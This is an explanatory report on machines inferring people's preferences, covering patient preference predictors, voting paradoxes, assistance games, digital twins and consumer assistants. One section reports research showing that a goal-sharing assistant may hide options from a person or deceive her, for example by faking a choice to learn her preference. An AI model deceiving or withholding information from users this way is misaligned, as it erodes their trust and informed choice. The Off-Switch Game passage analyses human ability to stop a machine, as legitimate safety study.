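### AI patient preference predictors

The philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", software that would predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version to use machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used facts that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more information about the individual's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6 per cent accurate.

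The models' accuracy needs to be compared with the share of people who wanted resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* analysed 1,469 older adults from the Swiss part of the same survey programme and found that 65.2 per cent wanted it. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. The best model's input data would then have improved its accuracy by only about five percentage points.

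The Swiss data also show why a correct prediction may not serve the patient. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after being resuscitated elsewhere, and those who overestimated it were more likely to want resuscitation. A system that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce the effects of this mistake, because it would predict the preferences people state rather than those they would hold on reflection.

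A more ambitious proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor or P4, would adapt a language model to one person. Marchegiani (2026) calls its source of information the patient's "digital footprint". *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) lists wearable data, recorded conversations and medical records among the sources such AI systems could use. It also warns that medical records often contain too little about the wishes of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such records could wrongly infer a preference about treatment from the effects of that mistrust.

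When the P4's proposers published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) in April, they had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of their original design. They call the Swiss result encouraging and note that two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a P4 could soon overcome the technical problems. NUS Medicine's page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but it gives no sample size or baseline, so the figure is hard to interpret. That prototype also learns by asking people about scenarios, not by passively observing them.

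Tests of general language models have had mixed results:

- Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 28 earlier choices by each patient. It predicted 70.5 per cent of their other choices between two cancer treatments.
- In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a conference poster from May 2026, the same team tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 per cent with one earlier choice to 80.0 per cent with five.
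- *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn an individual's moral views about who should receive a kidney. Twenty examples led to little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network that the researchers fitted to the same examples reached 82 per cent when respondents had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could remain undecided.

Both of Cheng's tests used synthetic patients. The kidney test generated them from a statistical model of real patients' answers, so GPT-4 had to predict choices that followed a known formula. GPT-4 is also old, and newer models may do better. Still, *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that 20 choices can contain enough information to personalise predictions, even when a language model fails to use it.

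Even with a better model, predictions would be hard to check. Earp and colleagues explain that an unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction, and one who dies without treatment never will. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that even among people who can still answer, about 30 per cent change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues recommend comparing predictors on hypothetical decisions, and where possible on people who are about to lose the ability to decide. This would show which method best predicts what people say they want, but not which treatment is best for them.

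### Three housemates and one living room

Most homes have more than one occupant, and their wishes conflict. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a living room, and the home system has correctly learned how each ranks three ways to spend the evening:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Quiet | Music | Film |
| Ben | Music | Film | Quiet |
| Chloe | Film | Quiet | Music |

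Ana and Chloe prefer quiet to music. Ana and Ben prefer music to a film. Ben and Chloe prefer a film to quiet. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the group's preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

If the system compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons determines which one it picks for the evening. If it compares quiet with music first, it picks a film. If it starts with music and a film, it picks quiet, and if it starts with a film and quiet, it picks music.

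Another method is the Borda count, which gives each option a point for every option that a person ranks below it. Here all three options get three points each. Suppose the system then adds a podcast, which Ana and Chloe rank just below quiet and Ben ranks last. Quiet now wins with six points, against five for the film, four for music and three for the podcast. Adding an option that everyone ranks below quiet has broken the tie in quiet's favour.

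The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method avoids all such problems. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

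The Borda count breaks the second condition, as the podcast shows. The Stanford chapter on combining preferences concludes that choosing a voting rule is a value judgement, so developers would still have to make that choice even with perfect sensor data.

It would help to know how strongly each person feels. If Ana has a migraine and the others hardly care, most people would choose quiet. But choices alone don't show whose preference is stronger. Here are two reward functions that Ana might have, along with one each for Ben and Chloe, on what we assume is a common scale:

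| | Quiet | Music | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she feels strongly | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Ana, if she feels mildly | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If Ana feels strongly, quiet has the highest total, with 105 points against 30 for music and 16 for a film. If she feels mildly, the film does, with 16 against 11 for music and 10 for quiet. Yet Ana would make the same choices in both cases, because her numbers in one case are 20 times her numbers in the other. Even her choices between gambles would be the same. For example, music is worth exactly as much to her in both cases as a 20 per cent chance of quiet and an 80 per cent chance of a film.

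Her mistakes don't show an observer how strongly she feels either, because under the Boltzmann rule their frequency depends on the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how reliably she chooses. She will choose quiet over music about 98 per cent of the time whether she feels strongly and β is 0.05 or she feels mildly and β is 1.

The system could look at what she gives up for quiet, such as £5 or a walk to the library, but £5 means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and walking is harder for some people than for others. It could compare heart rates, but some people's hearts react more than others' to the same feeling. Every comparison needs an assumption about how one person's scale relates to another's. Developers could score each person's options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and the film would narrowly win. But this would treat Ana's migraine as no more important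 than Ben's mild liking for music.

People would also have a reason to exaggerate. If the home gave more weight to whoever complained most, Ben could complain more. BBC Science Focus describes the extreme case, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", whose feelings are so intense that a system maximising total happiness gives it far more than its share. People may pretend to have feelings that intense even if nobody does.

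Some preferences also concern what other people do. Chloe might object to Ben playing violent games even when she is out. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences "nosy" and explains the economist Amartya Sen's result that no rule can always give each person control over some private choice and also always respect unanimous preferences. A home system would have to ignore some of its occupants' wishes or sometimes let one housemate control another's private life.

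Needs can settle some of these conflicts. Relief from a migraine matters more than a film, and people can usually agree on that without measuring anyone's feelings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour such agreements over adding up preferences. The housemates could agree to play no music after eleven, take turns on different nights, and keep quiet whenever someone is ill. The system could follow those rules without knowing whose preference was stronger, but it would still have to find out that Ana had a migraine.

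## How much does asking people help?

The easiest way to find out whether Ana has a migraine is to ask her. Many of the difficulties described so far come from watching people without talking to them, and an assistant could avoid some by also asking questions.

Asking a person one question can sometimes resolve an ambiguity that years of recordings cannot. In an earlier example, a system assigned a 60 per cent probability to the resident enjoying eating at night and 39 per cent to her failing to keep a resolution, however many nights it recorded. Suppose it asks whether she is trying to stop, and that 90 per cent of people who are trying would say yes, compared with 5 per cent of people who enjoy the habit. If she says yes, the probability that she is failing to keep a resolution rises to about 92 per cent.

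If she says no, the probability falls to about 6 per cent. But if the subject is embarrassing and 70 per cent of people who are trying to stop would deny it, a "no" should leave the probability at about 32 per cent. An answer is also behaviour, so the system still needs a human model to interpret it. That model is easier to get right, because people mostly agree on what "yes" means and agree much less on what an open fridge means.

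### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formal model behind Russell's proposal, the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same surroundings, and both receive the same reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)

Here *s* is the state, *a*_H is the person's action, *a*_R is the machine's action and θ describes what the person cares about. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a prior over θ and learns more as the game goes on. The machine shares the person's reward without copying her desires, so if it watches her make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee.

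Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is just doing the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that just doing the task is generally not the best way to teach a machine. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48, and the robot starts out treating every way of splitting one point between the two as equally likely.

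If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 points but shows that she values the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Someone who has forgotten about the sensors in her home will act as if the robot weren't there and make the two paperclips.

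Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games that also works when the person is not fully rational. In the larger games they solved, the person again chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for her by treating those actions as lessons.

### What a question is worth

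Quanta Magazine gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. The assistant estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Not booking is worth 0.

Suppose every value in that range is equally likely. Booking at once is then worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Harriet says yes whenever the value is positive. That happens 60 per cent of the time, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so it is better than booking at once if the time and annoyance of being asked take away less than 8 points.

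*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a machine can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person stop it. If the person always answers in her own interest and answering takes no time or effort, proposing is never worse than the other two options, and it is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to it being bad.

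Real people make mistakes. If Harriet always gave the wrong answer, she would get the room only when she disliked it, which would be worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, however much the room is worth to her, asking is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*:

| Wrong answers | Value of asking | Gain over booking at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 5.4 |
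| 20% | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 7.6 | −2.4 |

Above about 31 per cent, the assistant should book without asking, even if the question is free.

This may be too pessimistic, because people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose Harriet follows the Boltzmann rule and answers correctly 73 per cent of the time when the room is worth 10 or −10 to her, and 98 per cent of the time when it is worth 40 or −40. She is wrong about 14 per cent of the time overall, but loses only about 1.5 points on average. She would lose about 3.6 if the same number of mistakes were spread evenly over all values.

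Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. If Harriet agrees to whatever the assistant suggests, asking gives the same result as booking at once, except that she also has to answer a question. The resident may say yes to biscuits at 2 a.m. and regret it at breakfast, and asking her every night would only produce more of both answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not be able to switch it off.

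The value of a question also depends on how confident the assistant is. If it believed that the room was worth between −5 and +65, even a perfect answer would add only about 0.2 points, so it would rarely ask. A system that had drawn a confident but wrong conclusion from months of sensor data might therefore not ask the question that would correct it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, so making the system doubt everything would not solve the problem.

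### What different answers reveal

Information theory measures the information in an answer in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally probable possibilities, and a person's choice between two options gives at most one bit. A system would therefore need at least ten such choices to identify one of 1,024 equally probable sets of preferences.

The system would usually need more than ten choices. If it is already 90 per cent sure what someone will say, the answer gives only 0.47 bits on average. If people choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time, even the best question gives only about 0.53 bits, so the system would need about 19 choices instead of ten.

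A demonstration can contain much more information. If the resident makes 12 decisions with four options each while laying a table, her demonstration could give up to 24 bits. But some of those decisions reflect haste, habit or which plates were clean, and nothing in the recording identifies those decisions.

Choosing between two options is easier for people than demonstrating a task, and research cited in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) shows that people without expertise tend to do it more accurately. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a user compares two ways a robot could do the same job. In the first, the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before putting out the dishes. In the second, it leaves the cupboards open and puts out the dishes first. If the user picks the first, she may care about the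 cupboards, the serving order or both.

The researchers consider this ambiguity unavoidable because asking about one preference at a time would take too many questions. They trained a neural network to assign a probability to each explanation. Simulated users supplied all the answers, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with real people.

A well-chosen second question could resolve the ambiguity. The robot could offer to close the cupboards but serve the snacks last, or to leave the cupboards open but serve the snacks first. Someone who cares only about cupboards would pick the first, someone who cares only about snacks would pick the second, and someone who cares equally about both would have no preference. Choosing questions this way is called active preference learning. Narcomey and colleagues leave active preference learning to future work, and their robot asks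 at fixed intervals.

People can also rank demonstrations. Quanta Magazine describes an algorithm from Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that looks for what becomes more common as the demonstrations get better. A robot can then outperform all its teachers. This partly answers Christiano's objection that an accurate model of behaviour does not identify people's mistakes, since ranking lets people identify the mistakes themselves. For example, the resident could sort last month's evenings from best to worst, and the system could check whether the worst ones tended to end at the fridge.

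### Assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had mostly solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in Minecraft, a game in which players build things from blocks. The player sees a blueprint of a house and builds it with help from an assistant that cannot see the blueprint. If every goal were equally probable, identifying the right one would take over 1,300 yes-or-no questions. But houses have walls and roofs, so an assistant that has learned what they usually look like can infer a lot from a few blocks.

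An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method to help a player build a house learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero learns to predict the player's goal and next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated player, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179.

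The researchers then tested it with 16 people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. They gave 4.0 to an expert human assistant and 1.7 to an AI assistant trained to imitate human help.

AssistanceZero learns from what players do, including how they correct it, and never asks a question in words. If it builds the walls too high and the player removes one block, it removes the other excess blocks. Such a correction takes the player little effort and has much the same effect as answering a question.

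The choice of human model also affected the results here. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models based only on pursuing reward, including one that approximated the Boltzmann rule, predicted real players' actions poorly. Assistants trained with these models performed worst, while the best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

Minecraft still lacks the hardest parts of serving a person. The player knows which house she is supposed to build, the blueprint never changes, and she can easily remove a misplaced block. If an assistant wrongly encouraged the resident to move to another city, the move would be harder to undo.

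### When neither side sees everything

Both players in the Minecraft game can see every block, but in a home, the resident and the assistant may each know things the other doesn't. The resident knows how she feels, for example, while the assistant may know that the shop has closed. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games of this kind in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They proved that even an assistant that perfectly shares a person's goals can sometimes serve her best by hiding information.

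In one example, a person has to choose which version of a program to install, and only the assistant knows which versions will work with her other software. If the assistant cannot tell her, it should hide the versions that will not work, but if it can communicate freely, it does not need to hide anything. However, Emmons and colleagues point out that communicating takes people's time and effort, and that people and machines may misunderstand each other.

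In another example, an assistant deceives someone to learn which of two types of computer she prefers, because it will later have to choose between them for her. Only one type is currently available, but the assistant makes the options look like one of each and watches which she picks. She could make this deception unnecessary by telling the assistant what she prefers, although answering a question before every decision would be cumbersome.

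An assistant may also withhold details because they would lead the person to make more mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. The person learns which setting is better if she reads a summary, and also learns by how much if she reads the full manual. Under the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, she averages 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she chooses less carefully when she knows that only one point is at stake. The difference is tiny and depends on the assumed rule, so it is weak evidence for keeping real people less informed.

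### Predicting people from interviews

A system could ask many questions at the start, then use the answers to predict what the person would say later. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each person about their life and views for about two hours. A language model then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

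The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, so its results reflect a recent model:

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

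The last column divides each score by 79.5 per cent, because people are not perfectly consistent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 per cent reported in the 2024 version was a figure of this kind, not the share of answers the model got right. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises every method's score, and even giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent.

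Still, asking helps substantially. Interviews and surveys together closed about 65 per cent of the gap between the demographic predictions and people's own consistency. Shorter interviews might be nearly as good, since a random fifth of each transcript gave 67.1 per cent accuracy.

The interviews did not help predict choices involving real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which they decided how much money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed by only 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. The model tended to predict that people would maximise their earnings more than they did.

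### Digital twins

Other tests were less favourable. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people. Researchers can use these answers to build "digital twins", language models that answer as particular individuals. Early results looked promising, with the twins reaching 72 per cent accuracy, or 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

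In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average error by the range of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person says 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

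| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and economic preferences gave only slightly higher accuracy than 14 demographic facts, and the difference between these last two rows was not statistically significant.

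Accuracy can be high even if a model predicts the same answer for everyone. If answers on the 1-to-7 scale are evenly split between 3, 4 and 5, predicting 4 every time scores 0.89. Correlation is more informative here because it measures whether people who give higher answers also have higher predictions. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.20 means the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers between people.

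The two teams used different questions, personal data and measures, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about less familiar situations, which may be closer to what a home assistant would face. They also used older models. With Opus 5.5, predictions from interviews and surveys matched the actual person 73 per cent of the time and a generic prediction 64 per cent of the time, so the model was no longer just giving everyone similar answers.

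### Questions compared with sensors

None of these studies compared an interview with sensor data from the same people. The closest evidence comes from the cancer survivors described earlier. Adding their diary entries to the phone data helped much more with inferring whether they wanted to feel different than with inferring whether they were available.

Asking people is better for learning about their reasons and regrets, and about situations that have not happened yet, while sensors are better for things that people forget or do not notice, such as how often they wake at night. Smart glasses can record what a wearer sees and hears, along with eye movements, head movements and signals from the body, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers.

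A system can combine asking with observing. It could use its records to find three nights that do not fit the resident's usual pattern, then ask her about those instead of asking every morning. It should also keep observing after she answers, because the economic games suggest that even a long account of someone's life may not predict what that person does when something is at stake.

### What people cannot tell a system

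Harriet may gladly spend a minute discussing a hotel, but a home system makes many small decisions that are not worth an interruption. It could ask fewer questions by asking about general rules, such as whether it may ever wake her before seven, but people rarely foresee every exception to a rule.

People may also form a preference only when asked about it. The resident may never have considered whether she wants more company. She will probably answer if the system asks, but she might have answered differently if the question had been worded differently. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues gave a different answer to about one question in five after two weeks. Some had probably changed their minds or answered carelessly, while others may never have had a settled view. Asking the resident again in different words would help detect an unsettled view, although she might be more likely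 to say she wants more company because she has already said it once.

People have other preferences that are hard to put into words. This is a problem for assistance games, which usually assume that the person knows θ. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford University, told Quanta Magazine that if asked what they want from a self-driving car, people would say "collision avoidance". But very cautious cars drive too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. A passenger could still say which of two rides she preferred, even if she couldn't explain why.

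Comparisons do not help with things a person has never tried, such as the choir in the earlier example. The system could suggest that the resident go to one rehearsal, then ask her about it. But she might hate the first rehearsal and love the tenth, and a system that took her first answer as final would never find that out.

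## How near is this, and why do experts disagree?

Since at least 1991, computer scientists have been planning rooms that respond to the people in them. Most of the devices they imagined are now on sale. Systems that can work out what a person wants have developed much more slowly, and experts disagree about how much longer they will take.

### What earlier researchers expected

At Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, Mark Weiser's group built prototypes of tablets and electronic whiteboards, and experimented with badges that tracked where their wearers were in a building. Weiser (1991) predicted in *The Computer for the 21st Century* that "ubiquitous computing" would become the main way of using computers over the next twenty years. He expected a room to contain hundreds of computers, which people would stop noticing.

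This plan required little guessing about people. Weiser thought it needed no revolution in AI, because even a computer that can detect only which room it is in can adapt usefully. In one of his examples, an alarm clock uses sensor data to work out that a woman called Sal is about to wake, then asks her "coffee?" instead of guessing whether she wants any. The clock recognizes only "yes" and "no".

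Much of the hardware arrived within Weiser's twenty years, including tablets, large displays and fast wireless networks. *Interacting with 21st-Century Computers* (2012) agreed that technology could now help people without drawing attention to itself, but listed technical challenges that remained. But computers in general did not fade from view. Weiser wanted tablets that belonged to nobody and lay around like scrap paper, whereas most people now carry one phone with them and look at it often.

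In 2000 David Tennenhouse, then at Intel, called for "proactive computing". *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) recounts that he wanted systems to anticipate people's needs and act for them instead of waiting for commands. He expected billions of small computers in roads, buildings and machines to sense their surroundings and react faster than people can, while people supervised. Those devices now exist, and Lee cites estimates of 21.1 billion connected devices in 2025 and 611.5 million wearables shipped that year. Automatic control works well where everyone agrees on the aim, as with anti-lock brakes. It is much harder to apply to an evening at home, where the system would first have to find out what the people there want.

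A year later, an advisory group to the European Commission published four stories about daily life in 2010, written with the help of 35 experts. In *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001) describe the stories as plausible futures, not predictions, so it would be unfair to judge them as forecasts. But they rank the stories by how soon each could happen.

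*Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* places two of its stories nearest in time. In one, a business traveller called Maria enters a hotel room that adjusts to her taste. In the other, a digital double called D-Me answers Dimitrios's phone in his voice and decides which calls deserve his attention. The story of Carmen, who orders her groceries at breakfast, shares a car to work and avoids a traffic jam, is placed later because it needed so much infrastructure.

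Much of Carmen's day became ordinary before Dimitrios's did. People were booking shared rides, following live traffic directions and tracking their grocery orders long before many would have let software put off a call from their wife, as D-Me does. One likely reason is that Carmen mostly tells the system what she wants. She asks for a non-smoking driver, lists her shopping and has already named the wine that the system later finds on offer. D-Me, however, has to judge whether a call from his wife matters more to Dimitrios right now than his coffee break. It also works partly from old information, because he meant to update it regularly but never did.

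Burgelman, one of the report's compilers, later recalled that European policymakers had wanted a vision that went beyond infrastructure. Yet the report's five technology requirements were unobtrusive hardware, communications networks, networks of devices, natural interfaces, and dependability and security. None of these headings mentions the problem of learning what somebody wants. José, Rodrigues and Otero (2010) argued in *Ambient Intelligence* that much of the field was still building systems from scratch to implement the scenarios, when it should have been accumulating principles and solved problems.

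### What people can buy in late 2026

Since 2018, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, has had a feature called "hunches" that makes modest guesses about what people want. For example, it detects that a light is still on at night and offers to turn it off. In early 2021, Amazon began letting customers have Alexa act on hunches without asking first.

Amazon's 2021 article *Alexa enters the “age of self”* also describes what the company hoped to build. If a parent turned on the television five minutes before the children's football practice ended, a future assistant might remind them to collect the children. The article says that such systems did not yet exist. The reminder requires knowing when practice ends, who is collecting the children and whether the parent has already arranged something else, while a hunch about a lamp only requires knowing whether the lamp is usually on at that hour.

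Alexa was also learning from implicit complaints, such as a customer interrupting it to rephrase a request. This corrected 15 per cent of its errors automatically, but only after enough people had run into the same error. Amazon was still working on getting Alexa to learn individual tastes, for example that a particular customer who asks for "Wow" means the Kate Bush song and not Post Malone's.

A new group of assistants appeared in the autumn of 2026. The investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, names Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and a start-up's Instinct, followed by Anthropic's Duet. These assistants watch a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list, decide what to mention, and sometimes offer to do a task. Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch.

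Siegler says one of these assistants impresses him almost every day. One reminded him to answer a message by the deadline given in it, and another found old emails relevant to a question in a newer exchange. He is an enthusiast reporting his own experience, but even by his account the assistants are mostly reading what people have already written down, such as a request and its deadline. His examples show that the assistants are proactive and useful, but not that they can learn much from a silent person's movements or heartbeat.

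Smart glasses come closer to passive sensing. Yuan and colleagues list 12 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. All have several microphones, and nearly all have a stated camera resolution. They can recognise objects, translate, give directions and make recommendations. Continuous observation is harder because their batteries are small. Of the ten models with a published battery capacity, nine have between 160 and 272 milliamp-hours. At a typical 3.85 volts, a 250 milliamp-hour battery holds a little under one watt-hour, so it would last less than an hour if filming and processing video used one watt.

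Some manufacturers save power with a second, much smaller chip that listens for a wake word and tracks the wearer's movements while the main processor sleeps. This works well when the wearer asks for help, but less well for noticing that they have finished the oat milk without saying so, because the camera may be off when it happens.

### What limits the data

Even with better batteries, people may not want to be recorded. Weiser warned in 1991 that rooms full of connected sensors could make past totalitarianism look like anarchy, and the experts behind the European scenarios insisted on an off-switch within easy reach. In *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables*, Gangwar (2026) reports on a survey of more than 12,000 users and potential buyers of wearables in six markets. About 70 per cent wanted an AI agent they could talk to that would manage their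 devices and everyday tasks. Nearly half were interested in one that would learn their routines and act on its own. About 60 per cent of owners wanted their data kept private or shared only with their approval.

Qualcomm's survey found less interest in an assistant that learns routines than in one that takes instructions, even though Qualcomm makes chips for wearables and has a reason to find demand for them. Gangwar also points out that an assistant becomes less proactive the more often it has to ask permission. Muse asks before it sends a message or spends money, unless the user has turned that off.

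Processing data on the person's own device removes part of the conflict, because the assistant can use private recordings without sending them to the company. Perplexity, another AI company, handles personal data this way. But a company that does this learns less about when its assistant was wrong, and cannot easily combine its customers' data to train a better one.

Better prediction could reduce the supply of data. Simon Business School describes a mathematical model in which a company becomes good at using what people share to guess what they hide. Partial sharing then protects nobody, so users either share everything or become "digital hermits" who share nothing. This result is theoretical, and real people may be less consistent. But if users did split this way, developers would have almost no data on the people who care most about privacy, and an assistant trained on everyone else might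 misjudge when such a person wants to be left alone.

The European Union's AI Act also limits what can be inferred from sensor data. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes measurements of the body and behaviour. It does not treat pain or tiredness as an emotion.

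The ban does not cover homes, but the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. A home assistant that infers a resident's intentions from a wristband could therefore face rules that would not apply to one that reads her calendar.

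### Are there any forecasts?

There appears to be no published forecast of when machines will be able to infer people's preferences from sensor data. The nearest substitutes are forecasts about AI in general, which concern different abilities.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. They also use a demanding definition, under which a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

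Counsellors and personal assistants are among those professionals, and good ones are skilled at finding out what people want, largely by talking to them. A system could match all those professionals and still be unable to tell from sensors on a fridge door and a wristband why the resident is in the kitchen. The date could also be too late, since a thermostat can learn someone's tastes without having a lawyer's skills.

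The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in April 2026 that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Researchers can't yet estimate a similar trend for preference inference because they lack comparable measurements over several years. WAGIBench, the test of inferring goals from first-person video, dates only from October 2025.

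Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the goal is defined. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. "Inferring what people want" is much vaguer than either phrase.

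### Why the estimates differ

Experts disagree partly about what would count as success. If reminding Siegler about an email is enough, a system has already succeeded, but there is no agreed way to test whether a system serves people's reflective preferences.

Two reasonable standards for judging what people prefer, what they buy and how much they use it, can give very different results. Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025), in *Information and the Welfare Benefits from Differentiated Products*, compared the video games people owned with how much they played them. With full information before buying, these people could have had 90 per cent of their playing time for 40 per cent of what they spent. A system that perfectly predicted their purchases would therefore have reproduced a lot of wasteful spending.

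An optimist can read the same result differently. People choose games so badly that an assistant could help them without understanding them deeply, as long as it chose better than they do alone. That argument is fair for games, where playing time is at least some evidence of enjoyment. It is weaker for the resident's late-night biscuits, because she finishes them whether or not she is glad afterwards that she did.

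Experts also disagree about how well benchmark results predict performance in daily life, and optimists have strong evidence that models improve quickly on hard tests. When ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set.

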